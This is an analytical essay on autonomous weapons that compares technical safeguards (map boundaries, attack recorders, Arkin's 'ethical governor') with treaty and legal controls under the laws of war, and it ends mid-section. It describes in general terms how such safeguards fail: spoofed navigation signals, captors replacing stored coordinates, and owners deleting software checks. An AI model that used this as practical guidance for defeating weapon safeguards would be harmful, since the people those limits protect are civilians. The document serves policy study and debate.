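# Autonomous weapons: are technical safeguards easier to achieve than political and legal controls?

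## What autonomous weapons are and whom a safeguard must stop

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone choosing each one. The category includes older and simpler weapons than its popular name, "killer robots", suggests. Examples are guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, systems that protect a tank by destroying incoming rockets, and some drones that circle until they find a target. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, even counts landmines as an unsophisticated kind of autonomous weapon.

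Most of these weapons attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The ICRC sees armed forces becoming less strict about these targets and locations, and relying more on software to find targets. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV in November 2026, cites activists who say that drones that independently strike people or vehicles have so far appeared only in select instances. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

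As well as the diplomatic argument, there is a practical one about how to keep such a weapon within limits. Proposals range from rules in its software to treaties between its owners. Some engineers and arms control scholars think technical safeguards are easier to achieve than political and legal controls, and others think the reverse. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different ideas of whom a safeguard must stop.

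### Defined by what the weapon does

Once an autonomous weapon is activated, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. Software or a simple mechanism then compares the measurement with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the weapons policy group Article 36, defines this as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. If the measurement fits the profile, the weapon attacks. An autonomous weapon does not need a robot body or artificial intelligence (AI) to work this way. For a mine, the profile may be no more than a weight on a plate.

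The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The core problem, according to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that the surroundings, rather than the user, trigger the attack.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. They also thought the word "lethal", which diplomats usually put in front, was misleading, since whether anyone dies depends more on how people use a weapon than on its design. The CCW's expert group adopted a working description by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later reported to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

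Disputes over single words in the definition matter for safeguards. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded a dispute over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) included all three verbs by December of that year. With "identify" added, the definition might not cover a weapon that relies on a person to identify targets but then selects and attacks them alone.

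The chair also said for the record in the closing session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode counts even if its crew usually fires it by hand. A weapon also still meets the definition if a person has preset only a category of target, which the chair distinguished from personnel picking out a particular enemy formation themselves.

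Remotely operated weapons and decision-support software fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons. A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, and a person commands each of its attacks from a distance. It may steer itself, or stay locked on a target that its crew has picked, without being autonomous in this sense. Decision-support software sifts data and recommends targets, but people order the attack. The ICRC treats such software as a separate subject, though its questions and answers on military AI list over-reliance on the software's output as a risk. If an officer approves every recommendation after a glance, the weapon still falls outside the definition, even though the officer adds very little to the decision.

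### One attack, step by step

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes how an autonomous weapon works: sensors acquire data, algorithms classify the data against stored profiles, and a device applies force, with no person evaluating the data first. This process can be divided into smaller steps. Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship. A radar detects an object, and software identifies it as a missile, but only in the sense that its speed and course fit the profile of one. If several objects fit, something has to select which one to shoot at. The gun fires, and then someone or something assesses whether the missile is gone or the gun must fire again.

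Even specialists do not always agree on where one step of an attack ends and the next begins. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which covers weapons that "select and engage" targets and expressly includes those that a human supervisor can override. Heather Roff, a researcher who had catalogued 284 weapon systems by function, objected that nobody knew whether "select" meant "detect". The ambiguity matters in practice because, if software has already discarded most of what the sensors picked up, the person who "selects" is choosing from a list that a machine drew up.

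At each step a person may decide, supervise or be absent. If a person decides, nothing happens until they act, so a broken radio link or a distracted officer means no attack. A supervised attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, so it continues if the link breaks. The table sets out three existing arrangements.

| Step | Air defence gun in automatic mode (Phalanx) | Loitering munition (Harpy) | Remotely piloted drone (MQ-9 Reaper) |
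|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Sensor on board | Cameras and radar, which the crew watches |
| Identify | Software, under supervision | Software, nobody present | Crew, perhaps with software's advice |
| Select | Software, under supervision | Software, nobody present | Crew |
| Fire | Software, unless the supervisor stops it | Software, nobody present | Crew |
| Assess | Software and crew | Nobody on the spot: the munition destroys itself in the strike | Crew, through the cameras |

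Phalanx is an American gun for the last-ditch defence of ships. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey of existing systems, found that defensive weapons like this fire autonomously only when a human would be too slow. The ICRC adds that an operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But when a weapon fires autonomously because a human would be too slow, its supervisor also has little time to intervene. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in half a minute, so the supervisor must notice a mistake within that time to stop it.

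The Israeli Harpy flies over an area and dives on radars that match its target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that people set in advance how long such a weapon may loiter, over what area and against which category of target. The weapon then attacks a matching target without further human judgement. In 2017 they knew of no other type of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself. They also found that the performance of recognition software, which dates from the 1970s, dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather.

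The Reaper's crew sits at a ground station, possibly on another continent, and commands each shot. But the table's columns describe modes of use as much as machines, and a switch or a software update can move some weapons from one column to another. Outsiders may not be able to tell which mode was used in an attack, because public information does not always establish how far people took part, as Anews noted in an explainer on the 2026 talks.

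### The rules an attack has to satisfy

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties apply to every attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, so it rules out attacking civilians and soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. A warship is a military target by its nature, but the status of other objects can depend on how they are being used. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning but may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. The bus has the same shape and heat at both times.

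The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This judgment holds only for a particular time and place. Destroying a radar beside a school, for example, may be lawful at night but not when children are in class.

Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan and carry out an attack must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or moment, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what was expected. An operator who has lost contact with the weapon can no longer call off the attack.

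A soldier firing a rifle applies these duties to a target in view. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them in advance to every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active, and the ICRC concludes that this is possible only under tight limits. The ICRC also holds that people must make these judgements themselves, but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found states and experts divided on that. Some think the law governs only effects and so allows any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. Others think it requires human judgement whatever the results. The dispute over the standard of "meaningful human control" is part of this disagreement.

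### Four ways for a limit to fail

A technical safeguard is a hardware or software feature that prevents, limits or records what a weapon does. It can fail through malfunction. An outside adversary can jam or deceive it from a distance, and a captor can open the weapon in a workshop. The weapon's own side may also want to remove the limit. That side includes the operator (the person or unit that activates and supervises the weapon) and the owner (the state or group that possesses it and can order changes to it). All of these threats except malfunction involve tampering, which means deliberately altering, disabling or deceiving a safeguard.

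Both the people who capture autonomous weapons and those who own them are a practical concern. In its working paper, the ICRC cites experience with other weapons and warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons built to attack people.

One simple safeguard is a boundary that keeps an armed drone inside a rectangle on a map. It needs an estimate of the drone's position, usually from satellite navigation; a stored set of coordinates; a rule that keeps comparing the two; and an action if the drone reaches the line, such as turning back and refusing to fire. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues list such spatial limits among the controls on a weapon's "parameters of use", along with limits on time and types of target. The boundary is attractive because it does not require software to tell a soldier from a farmer. For the same reason, it does not protect a farmer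 inside the rectangle, so its value depends on someone choosing an area without farmers.

Guarding against malfunction is ordinary engineering. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second, compares its position with the map once a second, needs four seconds to turn and may misjudge its position by 30 metres. In the worst case it overshoots by 50 × (1 + 4) + 30 = 280 metres, so the designer sets the programmed boundary at least 280 metres inside the real one. The software must also apply the boundary to the target's position, or a drone just inside it could fire at something beyond it. Testing can show how often sensors drift and whether the margin is wide enough, and a second, independent position sensor reduces the remaining risk. Someone may still type in the wrong coordinates, and the usual remedy is to have a second person check them.

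That margin is little use against an adversary who transmits false navigation signals. Chance errors cluster around the true position, but an enemy can choose an error of three kilometres as easily as one of thirty metres. The drone's computer then places it inside the rectangle while it flies over a town. A designer can check the satellite signal against motion sensors or the terrain below, neither of which depends on an outside radio signal. Someone must also decide how the drone should respond when these positions differ, which is a military and legal choice even though it is written into the software. If the drone stops attacking, civilians are safer, but the enemy learns that a cheap transmitter disables the weapon. If it carries on, the boundary protects no one whenever there is interference.

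An autonomous weapon can work without a radio link, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac count among its distinctive features. Jamming that would cut a remotely operated drone off from its orders may therefore leave an autonomous one searching for targets, with no way for anyone to recall it. So the boundary has to work on board, without instructions from outside.

A captor with weeks to work on the drone can replace the stored coordinates, or the computer that reads them, without deceiving the sensors, so redundant sensors don't help. Security depends on whether the drone accepts a new map only from someone who holds a secret key, and whether the motors and warhead will work without the original computer. The defender has some advantages here, because the captor may lack the keys, the manuals, the spare parts and the manufacturer's help.

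The operator has most of the access that a captor lacks. Setting the weapon's geographic boundary is part of the operator's job, since the front line moves and a boundary set last week may be useless today. A unit under fire from just beyond the boundary also has an obvious reason to move it, and can do so without breaking any safeguard. An owner that wants to restrain its own troops can reserve changes to a higher headquarters, or require two people to approve them, and keep a record that the unit cannot erase. These measures work because the owner has authority over the operator and holds the keys.

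Nobody stands in that position over the state that owns the weapon. A state that wants a larger rectangle can order its headquarters to approve one, have its engineers remove the check, or buy the next batch without it. It can also leave the safeguard in place and draw the rectangle around a city, and the software will enforce that boundary. Engineering can make a change slower, more expensive or harder to hide, but this helps only if someone outside the state is watching and can respond. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues advised states to base new limits on human obligations and responsibilities instead of "technological fixes", because technology changes. A second and probably stronger reason is that the owner can rewrite the fix.

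## The claim that the technical problems are the easier ones

People who think the technical problems are the easier ones often have a particular device in mind. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, proposes a recorder. He wants states to ban autonomous weapons, keep remotely operated ones, and record every attack by an uncrewed weapon so that inspectors can later check that a person ordered it. He sees no big technical hurdle. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, the software that would protect the records is widely used, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. He writes that the main problem is political will.

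A more general argument is that an engineer who builds a safeguard usually has one customer, can write down what the device must do, and can keep testing until it does. A diplomat has to persuade rival states to give up something they want, and each must trust the others to do the same. By Altmann's count, more than 100 states had called for legally binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2024, and 10 opposed them. Under the CCW's consensus rule, those 10 could block negotiations, and a decade of talks had produced only voluntary guidelines.

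Altmann's own claim is narrower than the general argument. He says that most of the parts of a recorder exist, but he wants more research before anyone relies on the whole. Someone still has to devise rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they strike, and to study systematically how a state might cheat. The second gap is serious because the recorder is meant to catch a state that is trying to hide something. Until people have tried hard to defeat it, having cheap and familiar parts doesn't show that the technical problem is easy.

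### Engineers and officials who expect machines to obey the law

Other proponents would build the safeguard into the weapon's decisions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to work on software that turns the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire) into prohibitions and obligations. The weapon may fire only if the attack satisfies all of them. *Killing Made Easy*, a critical essay by Noel Sharkey from around 2010, describes the result as a collection of complicated if-then statements.

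Arkin's case rests largely on how people behave in war. He pointed to a 2006 official survey that found worrying conduct and attitudes among many US soldiers and marines in Iraq. A machine would not act out of anger or revenge, he argued, and it would be an improvement if it broke the law less often than those troops, though he did not take success for granted. John Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, proposed a smaller task, in which machines attack only other machines and leave any attack on people to humans. The software would then have to recognise a gun or a rocket launcher, but would never have to decide whether the person beside it was a soldier.

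Christopher Ford gave an official version of the claim in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), while he was a US Assistant Secretary of State. He argued that whether machines can make correct decisions in combat is an "empirical question" that testing could answer. But he thought international verification of a ban was "entirely unworkable". He argued that states would not hand over the source code of their best weapons, that inspectors could not know whether a state had held something back, and that its engineers could change the program as soon as the inspectors had approved it. A ban would therefore restrain only the governments that keep their promises.

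Ford was speaking for a government that opposed a ban, but his point about software does not depend on that position. Altmann, who wants a ban, also considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. Unlike Ford, he thinks there is a way around this problem, which is to check attacks after they have happened.

Evidence that autonomous weapons are easy to build does not show that they are easy to restrain. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the AI researcher Stuart Russell recalls, for example, advising the CCW's members in 2015 on whether such weapons were feasible. Arms control groups were predicting them within 20 to 30 years, but his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops", and he concluded that all the components already existed. He adds that a weapon that works 80 per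 cent of the time meets military standards, and that a buyer worried about failures can send three weapons instead of one.

That reasoning does not carry over to safeguards, because redundancy makes an attack more reliable but also increases the risk to civilians. If each of the three weapons has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent. But if each failure is a strike on the wrong person, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, and it rises with every extra weapon.

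### The case that software cannot make the judgement

Sharkey, a computer scientist, points out that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language. The instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is simple, but it requires a definition of "civilian" that can be written as code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol that supplements it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, adding that people in doubtful cases count as civilians. A lawyer can work with this, but a programmer cannot turn it into a procedure.

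A better definition would not be enough either, because the weapon would still need enough information to apply it. Its sensors may establish that an object is a person, but in a war against insurgents the person's intentions matter too. Sharkey gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. He thinks Canning's proposal to target weapons rather than people only replaces one difficulty with another, since a machine can seldom hit a gun without hitting whoever holds it. The machine might also mistake a child's ice cream for a gun, or an enemy might put weapons on the roof of a school to draw an attack.

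Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey knows of no objective measure for either civilian harm or military advantage. Commanders make this judgement subjectively all the time, and can be held accountable for it. A court cannot punish a machine, so responsibility would have to fall on someone in the chain of manufacturers, programmers, generals and operators, and he doubts that anyone could say whom.

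Some of this argument is dated, because image recognition has improved greatly since 2010. Modern systems also learn categories from labeled examples, so they don't need a written definition of "civilian", but people who disagree about who counts as a civilian will also disagree about the labels. Better cameras do not help with proportionality, because there is no scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Sharkey also concedes that if all enemy fighters wore clear uniforms, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment.

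According to Russell, Human Rights Watch, an organisation that investigates atrocities, wrote to him in 2013 to ask him to support a ban. It warned that autonomous weapons might kill children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, holds that machines lack the judgement that distinction and proportionality demand. If that is right, no amount of money will let the engineers complete their project, whereas states have banned weapons before. In his essay, Sharkey asks not for a ban but for discussion of how to limit the weapons' range and actions, and for new laws to constrain their use.

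Past bans give this side some evidence. Russell cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding projectiles below 400 grams and still roughly holds. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked fairly well partly because they are morally simple. Altmann argues that armed forces do not yet depend on weapons that search a region for targets, so a ban would not take away anything they feel they need. He warned in 2024 that this opportunity might close within a few years.

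But Russell also thinks that both sides made a mistake by arguing about accuracy. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that they hit the wrong people, a more accurate weapon removes the objection. He fears cheap weapons that need no supervision, because a few people could release a million of them at once and direct them at, say, every man of fighting age in a city. Better target recognition would make that attack easier. So if Russell is right about the main danger, solving the problem that Arkin and Sharkey are arguing over would not reduce it.

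### Why lawyers need engineers, and engineers need lawyers

A third group doubts that anyone can solve the technical and legal problems separately. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) start from the engineers' position. They follow Arkin in aiming for a machine that behaves better than human soldiers, not a perfect one, and they call target discrimination a technical challenge that advances in programming could resolve. Even by that standard, they find the challenge "daunting".

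Lin and colleagues also raise a difficulty that programming cannot remove. If a force orders its machines to minimise civilian deaths, does that rule out an attack when the expected civilian deaths exceed the combatant deaths, or when they reach half that number? May the machine kill five civilians to kill one senior commander? A program may need a specific number, and the law does not provide one. Someone with legal and military authority would have to choose it, and an engineer who chose it alone would in effect be making law.

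Policy can also make the engineering easier. Lin and colleagues suggest confining armed robots at first to a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting where commanders can reasonably presume that civilians have fled. Other suggestions are to allow attacks only on weapons, to avoid programming the machine to defend itself so that it can hold its fire, or to fit it with less lethal weapons until it has proved reliable. Each of these reduces the judgement the software needs. The kill box, like the boundary on a map, still depends on someone choosing an area without civilians.

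In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, shows the same dependence by looking at treaties. He points out that older arms control treaties defined a category of hardware, such as tanks, and then counted it. This is hard to do for autonomous weapons, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input, and engineers could add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. He therefore wants states to agree on how much people must control, which varies with the weapon's design and the setting.

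Sauer accepts that a frigate's defences may fire autonomously if their designers have restricted them to incoming anti-ship missiles and the crew switches that mode on only briefly, in open sea. For a tank in a city, he would want a person who understands the situation to fire every shell. To write rules like these, diplomats need to know what a system can recognise, how quickly it fires and what its operator sees. Based on the evidence available in 2021, he thought technology could not yet deliver the better compliance with the law that its supporters promise, though it might one day.

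Lawyers and programmers also need different kinds of language. Sauer defends hard-to-define terms in international law, noting that neither "civilian" nor "proportionality" has an exact definition and that both remain central. Lawyers can interpret such terms case by case, and vague wording is often what rival delegations can accept, but programmers cannot use it. The parties may reach an agreement more easily because they have left its hardest question to the engineers.

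### Four tests of "easier"

One test of how difficult a problem is is whether the people concerned agree on what success would be. They do when the task is to keep a drone inside a boundary on a map. For choosing human targets, Lin and colleagues would accept a machine whose mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's, but an average can conceal a higher risk for some civilians. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilians they meet, at random, and a machine wrongly attacks only 5, all of them among the 50 who are carrying long tools. The total halves, but the risk for people with tools rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. An engineer can report those figures but cannot decide whether they count as success. Treaty negotiators have a similar problem with "human control", which many states endorse without agreeing on how much of it they want.

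The number of parties who must consent also matters. A state can put a boundary into its own drones without asking anyone. Altmann's recorder requires every state in the treaty to let inspectors collect data, and under the CCW a single member can prevent negotiations from starting. Some political controls need fewer states to agree. Russell notes that the United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and that the treaty against anti-personnel mines grew out of a campaign that six private organisations started. However, an agreement made without the main owners of a weapon does not bind them.

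Ford's argument depends mostly on measurement, where engineering often has an advantage. If a safeguard passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000, because a safeguard that failed at that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Lin and colleagues warn that battlefields differ from test sites and that the software may run to millions of lines. Measurement also requires an agreed right answer. Testers can count how often a weapon misreads a radar signal, but not how often it gets proportionality wrong unless people first settle what the correct judgement was. Outsiders checking whether a state obeys a treaty face a different difficulty because the state controls most of the evidence.

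Trials measure only chance failures, so even a low failure rate does not show that a safeguard will withstand tampering by an opponent with access to it. Lin and colleagues observe that an enemy may exploit a switch meant for shutting down a runaway robot. The weapon's owner has better access to the safeguard than any enemy. Political controls have opponents too. Ford points out that Russia and Syria both used chemical weapons while belonging to the treaty that bans them, which has inspectors.

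The claim that the technical problems are easier is most convincing for protection against malfunction, which does well on all four tests. It is much weaker for a safeguard that must judge proportionality, because there is no agreement on what counts as success, or for one that must restrain its owner, because the owner controls the safeguard.

### Inventing a safeguard and getting armed forces to keep it

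Much of the disagreement about which problems are easier comes from comparing the invention of safeguards with their adoption. Inventing a safeguard means finding a design that would work if people used it, while adoption requires armed forces to buy it, switch it on and leave it on even when it hinders them.

| | What he treats as workable | What he treats as the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Altmann | Inventing a recorder of attacks | Getting states to adopt it |
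| Ford | Testing whether a weapon decides correctly | Making rival states keep to a ban |
| Sharkey | Laws that limit what the weapons may do | Inventing software that can judge who is a civilian |
| Russell | A simple ban, once states accept it | Getting the major powers to accept it |

Altmann compares a technical invention with its political adoption, so the technical part unsurprisingly looks easier. Ford compares tests that a state runs on its own weapons with checks on what its rivals do. Sharkey compares the hardest kind of software with laws that states have not yet agreed to. A fairer comparison would look at how hard technical safeguards and political and legal controls are to invent, and separately at how hard they are to get adopted.

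Inventing a legal rule can be quick. When Human Rights Watch first wrote to Russell, he suggested a one-sentence code of conduct barring computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. He then spent years learning why governments would not accept such an obvious rule. His experience supports Altmann's view that political will is the main problem, but only because the rule took no effort to invent.

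Adopting a technical safeguard is also a political matter, and how hard it is depends on whom the safeguard protects. Armed forces have good reason to fix faults that endanger their own troops. Lin and colleagues cite a robotic cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007 and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. In the same year the US Army sent three armed ground robots to Iraq, but as far as Sharkey could tell, it never used them in action. One explanation he reports is that a gun had moved when it should not have, and another is that Taliban fighters could tip such a robot over and take its weapon. If either is true, the army held the robots back to protect its own side, although no treaty required it to.

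Safeguards that mainly protect foreign civilians benefit a weapon's owner less. Sauer argues that the chief military attraction of autonomy is speed, because the weapon doesn't have to wait for a distant person to decide. A safeguard that makes it wait removes much of the reason for buying it. He contrasts autonomy with blinding lasers, which states banned while they were still exotic niche weapons that armed forces could give up without losing much. Canning also worried that other countries would copy the American technology without the same safeguards. An army that expects to meet a faster enemy will be tempted to remove its own safeguards.

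Official procedures may not prevent this. The US military reviews new weapons for compliance with the law. But Sharkey reports that when it put Hellfire missiles on the Predator, a remotely operated drone, military lawyers decided that no new review was needed, because the missiles had already passed and so had the drone, as a surveillance aircraft. Lin and colleagues add that defence organisations might pay for research on robot ethics and then ignore it. They think outsiders would notice, though perhaps only after people had been harmed.

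States can also abandon what they have adopted. They have let arms control treaties lapse, including one that limited tanks and artillery in Europe and another that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A government normally announces its withdrawal from a treaty, so its rivals can respond, but it can delete a check from a weapon's software without telling anyone or changing how the weapon looks.

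## Writing the laws of war into software

Someone has to write a legal check into a weapon's software before a government can delete it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an early attempt at this kind of check, was unrelated to weapons. It examined how a program could obey a rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids robots to hurt people or to stand by while people get hurt.

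The programs they had in mind were planners, which take a goal and a list of possible actions and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search does not favour harmless sequences. In one of their examples, a planner told to bring disk use below 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

### What "harm" had to mean

A program cannot check directly whether something is harmful, so Weld and Etzioni replaced "harmful" with conditions that it can check. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the program must never make false, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape". A "restore" constraint is weaker, because the program may break the condition while it works as long as it restores it at the end, for instance by recompressing the files it had to open. A human order can override a restore constraint but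 not a dont-disturb constraint.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If they conflict, it has four options:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- Confront: the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, so the planner makes sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- Evade: the planner satisfies the constraint in another way, for example by copying the file to tape first.
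- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

If a file has no backup, the planner can't use the first two options, because the file exists and deleting it always removes it. The planner has to archive the file or leave it alone.

The constraints forbid only new violations. If a private file is already open to everyone when the program starts, the program doesn't have to protect it. This limit keeps the constraints from contradicting one another, and checking a single action against them takes little computing time.

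But the method works only if the program has complete and correct information about its starting point, nothing else changes the world in the meantime, and every action has exactly the predicted result. These conditions nearly hold in a filing system, but not in a battle, where the enemy hides, civilians move and missiles miss. Weld and Etzioni themselves considered weakening these assumptions the most important open question.

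Weld and Etzioni also left trade-offs unsolved. A dont-disturb constraint is all or nothing, but many goals require using something up. They observed that making an omelette means breaking eggs, and asked how many. Finding the plan that breaks the fewest could mean examining every possible plan. Proportionality poses a similar problem about harm to people, and it is harder because even the smallest possible loss may still be too large.

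### A veto between the controller and the gun

With Army funding, Arkin's group built an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that fires. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor permits or blocks it.

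The governor has no sensors of its own and relies on separate recognition software, which assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. People set how much certainty each class requires before the mission. The governor combines the software's reports with maps and orders to produce statements that are either true or false, such as that the software has identified the target with enough certainty, that the target is inside the permitted zone, or that it is near a cultural landmark.

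The governor then applies its rules, each of which is a logical formula labeled with its origin and whether it is switched on. It checks the prohibitions first, such as one against attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, and vetoes the proposed attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it vetoes the attack even if the attack would be lawful.

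If an attack passes both checks, another part of the program estimates civilian harm. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries different release points, discards any that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest expected civilian damage. It then compares that damage with a table of five levels of military necessity, which allows no damage at the lowest level, low damage at the second, medium damage at the third and fourth, and high damage at the fifth. If the damage is too great for the target's level, the program tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapons are left, it vetoes the attack.

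The result is either a veto or permission to use a particular weapon from a particular position. After a veto, the robot continues its mission, and the operator and the planning software receive a message naming the rule that blocked the attack.

### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The program treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

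In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points where the blast would damage either building and found one that spared both. The attack might still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor permitted it because the table allowed limited civilian harm for a target of that importance.

These runs showed that the software followed its rules, but they did not test whether the rules were right or whether a real drone could have supplied the facts. The simulator provided the convoy's identity and the taxi's position, and the group described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of the work. The group had also made up the blast radii and the table for the demonstration. At the highest level of necessity, the same table would have permitted high civilian damage, and the apartment building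 might have lost its protection.

The governor blocks an attack if the software is unsure that the target is an enemy, but it can allow an attack near civilians whom no sensor or map has recorded. This is because a prohibition blocks an attack only when its formula is true. If a clinic opened last week and isn't on any map, the software has no statement that the target is near a clinic, so the prohibition has no effect. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem by assuming complete information.

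### The critics and Arkin's replies

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends on information from recognition software that others have yet to develop. By itself it cannot tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. He also says that it has no inference engine, which is unfair because the prototype contained a logic interpreter. But the interpreter could reason only about the statements it received, so his main objection stands.

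Replying to his critics in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes much of this. He describes his work as "baby-steps" and a proof of concept, and does not claim it is ready for use. The profound problems that remain, he says, include recognising targets and recognising people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded. But he still judges robots against human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot.

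This is Arkin's best argument, because engineers can build a machine to hold fire without first solving the problem of recognition. He also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This second argument is weaker, because recognition software can misread a scene in different ways.

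Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to do the least damage, and US forces already had software for this, which they called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where the software finds a munition that would kill 50 of them instead of all of them. This solves the easy problem, but 50 deaths may still be far too many for what the strike would achieve.

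People supplied the governor's answer to the hard problem when they filled in its table and rated the target's importance. The program later applies their judgement to a taxi they did not know would be there.

Arkin later responded by narrowing the task. In his counterpoint to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he recommends autonomous weapons only for missions with "bounded morality", where the weapon has to meet moral standards only in situations its designers planned for. He would use them alongside soldiers, with a way for people to override them, and in intense wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies, so that the weapons encounter fewer civilians. His examples include guarding a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms. Room clearing is a surprising example, because civilians often shelter in rooms.

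He supported a moratorium rather than a ban, but did not rule out a ban if researchers could not reduce civilian casualties this way. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also argues that critics have underrated the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings. He still considers such targeting unethical because it fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, an objection that better target recognition would not answer.

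Sharkey also objects to the word "ethical". He describes a care home owner who saves money by letting the residents freeze, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The people who required the thermostat made an ethical decision, but nobody would call the thermostat itself ethical. The distinction matters in practice because a thermostat will hold a dangerous temperature just as reliably if someone changes the setting.

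The same is true of the governor. Each of its rules can be switched off. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an essay that supports Arkin, accepts that an operator could override a robot's refusal to fire and that other armed forces could design their robots differently.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, makes the opposite criticism of the governor. He expects that a fixed set of rules, unable to learn, would block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon would be useless to an army. In his own scheme, the weapon compiles a coded description of each target and can attack only if the description fits a rule. One rule allows it to attack a target whose behaviour it has learned to treat as hostile, so recognition errors matter even more than in Arkin's design. Musandu still leaves judgements about military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation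 to the people who send the weapon out.

The governor may never have been used outside the laboratory. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department planned to use it, Arkin said he had submitted the project and received little or no feedback, though the department was still talking to him.

### Turning "excessive" into a number

An engineer coding the law of proportionality has to define "excessive" in terms a program can compute. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, admitted that programming a robot to comply with the laws of war might be harder than it sounds.

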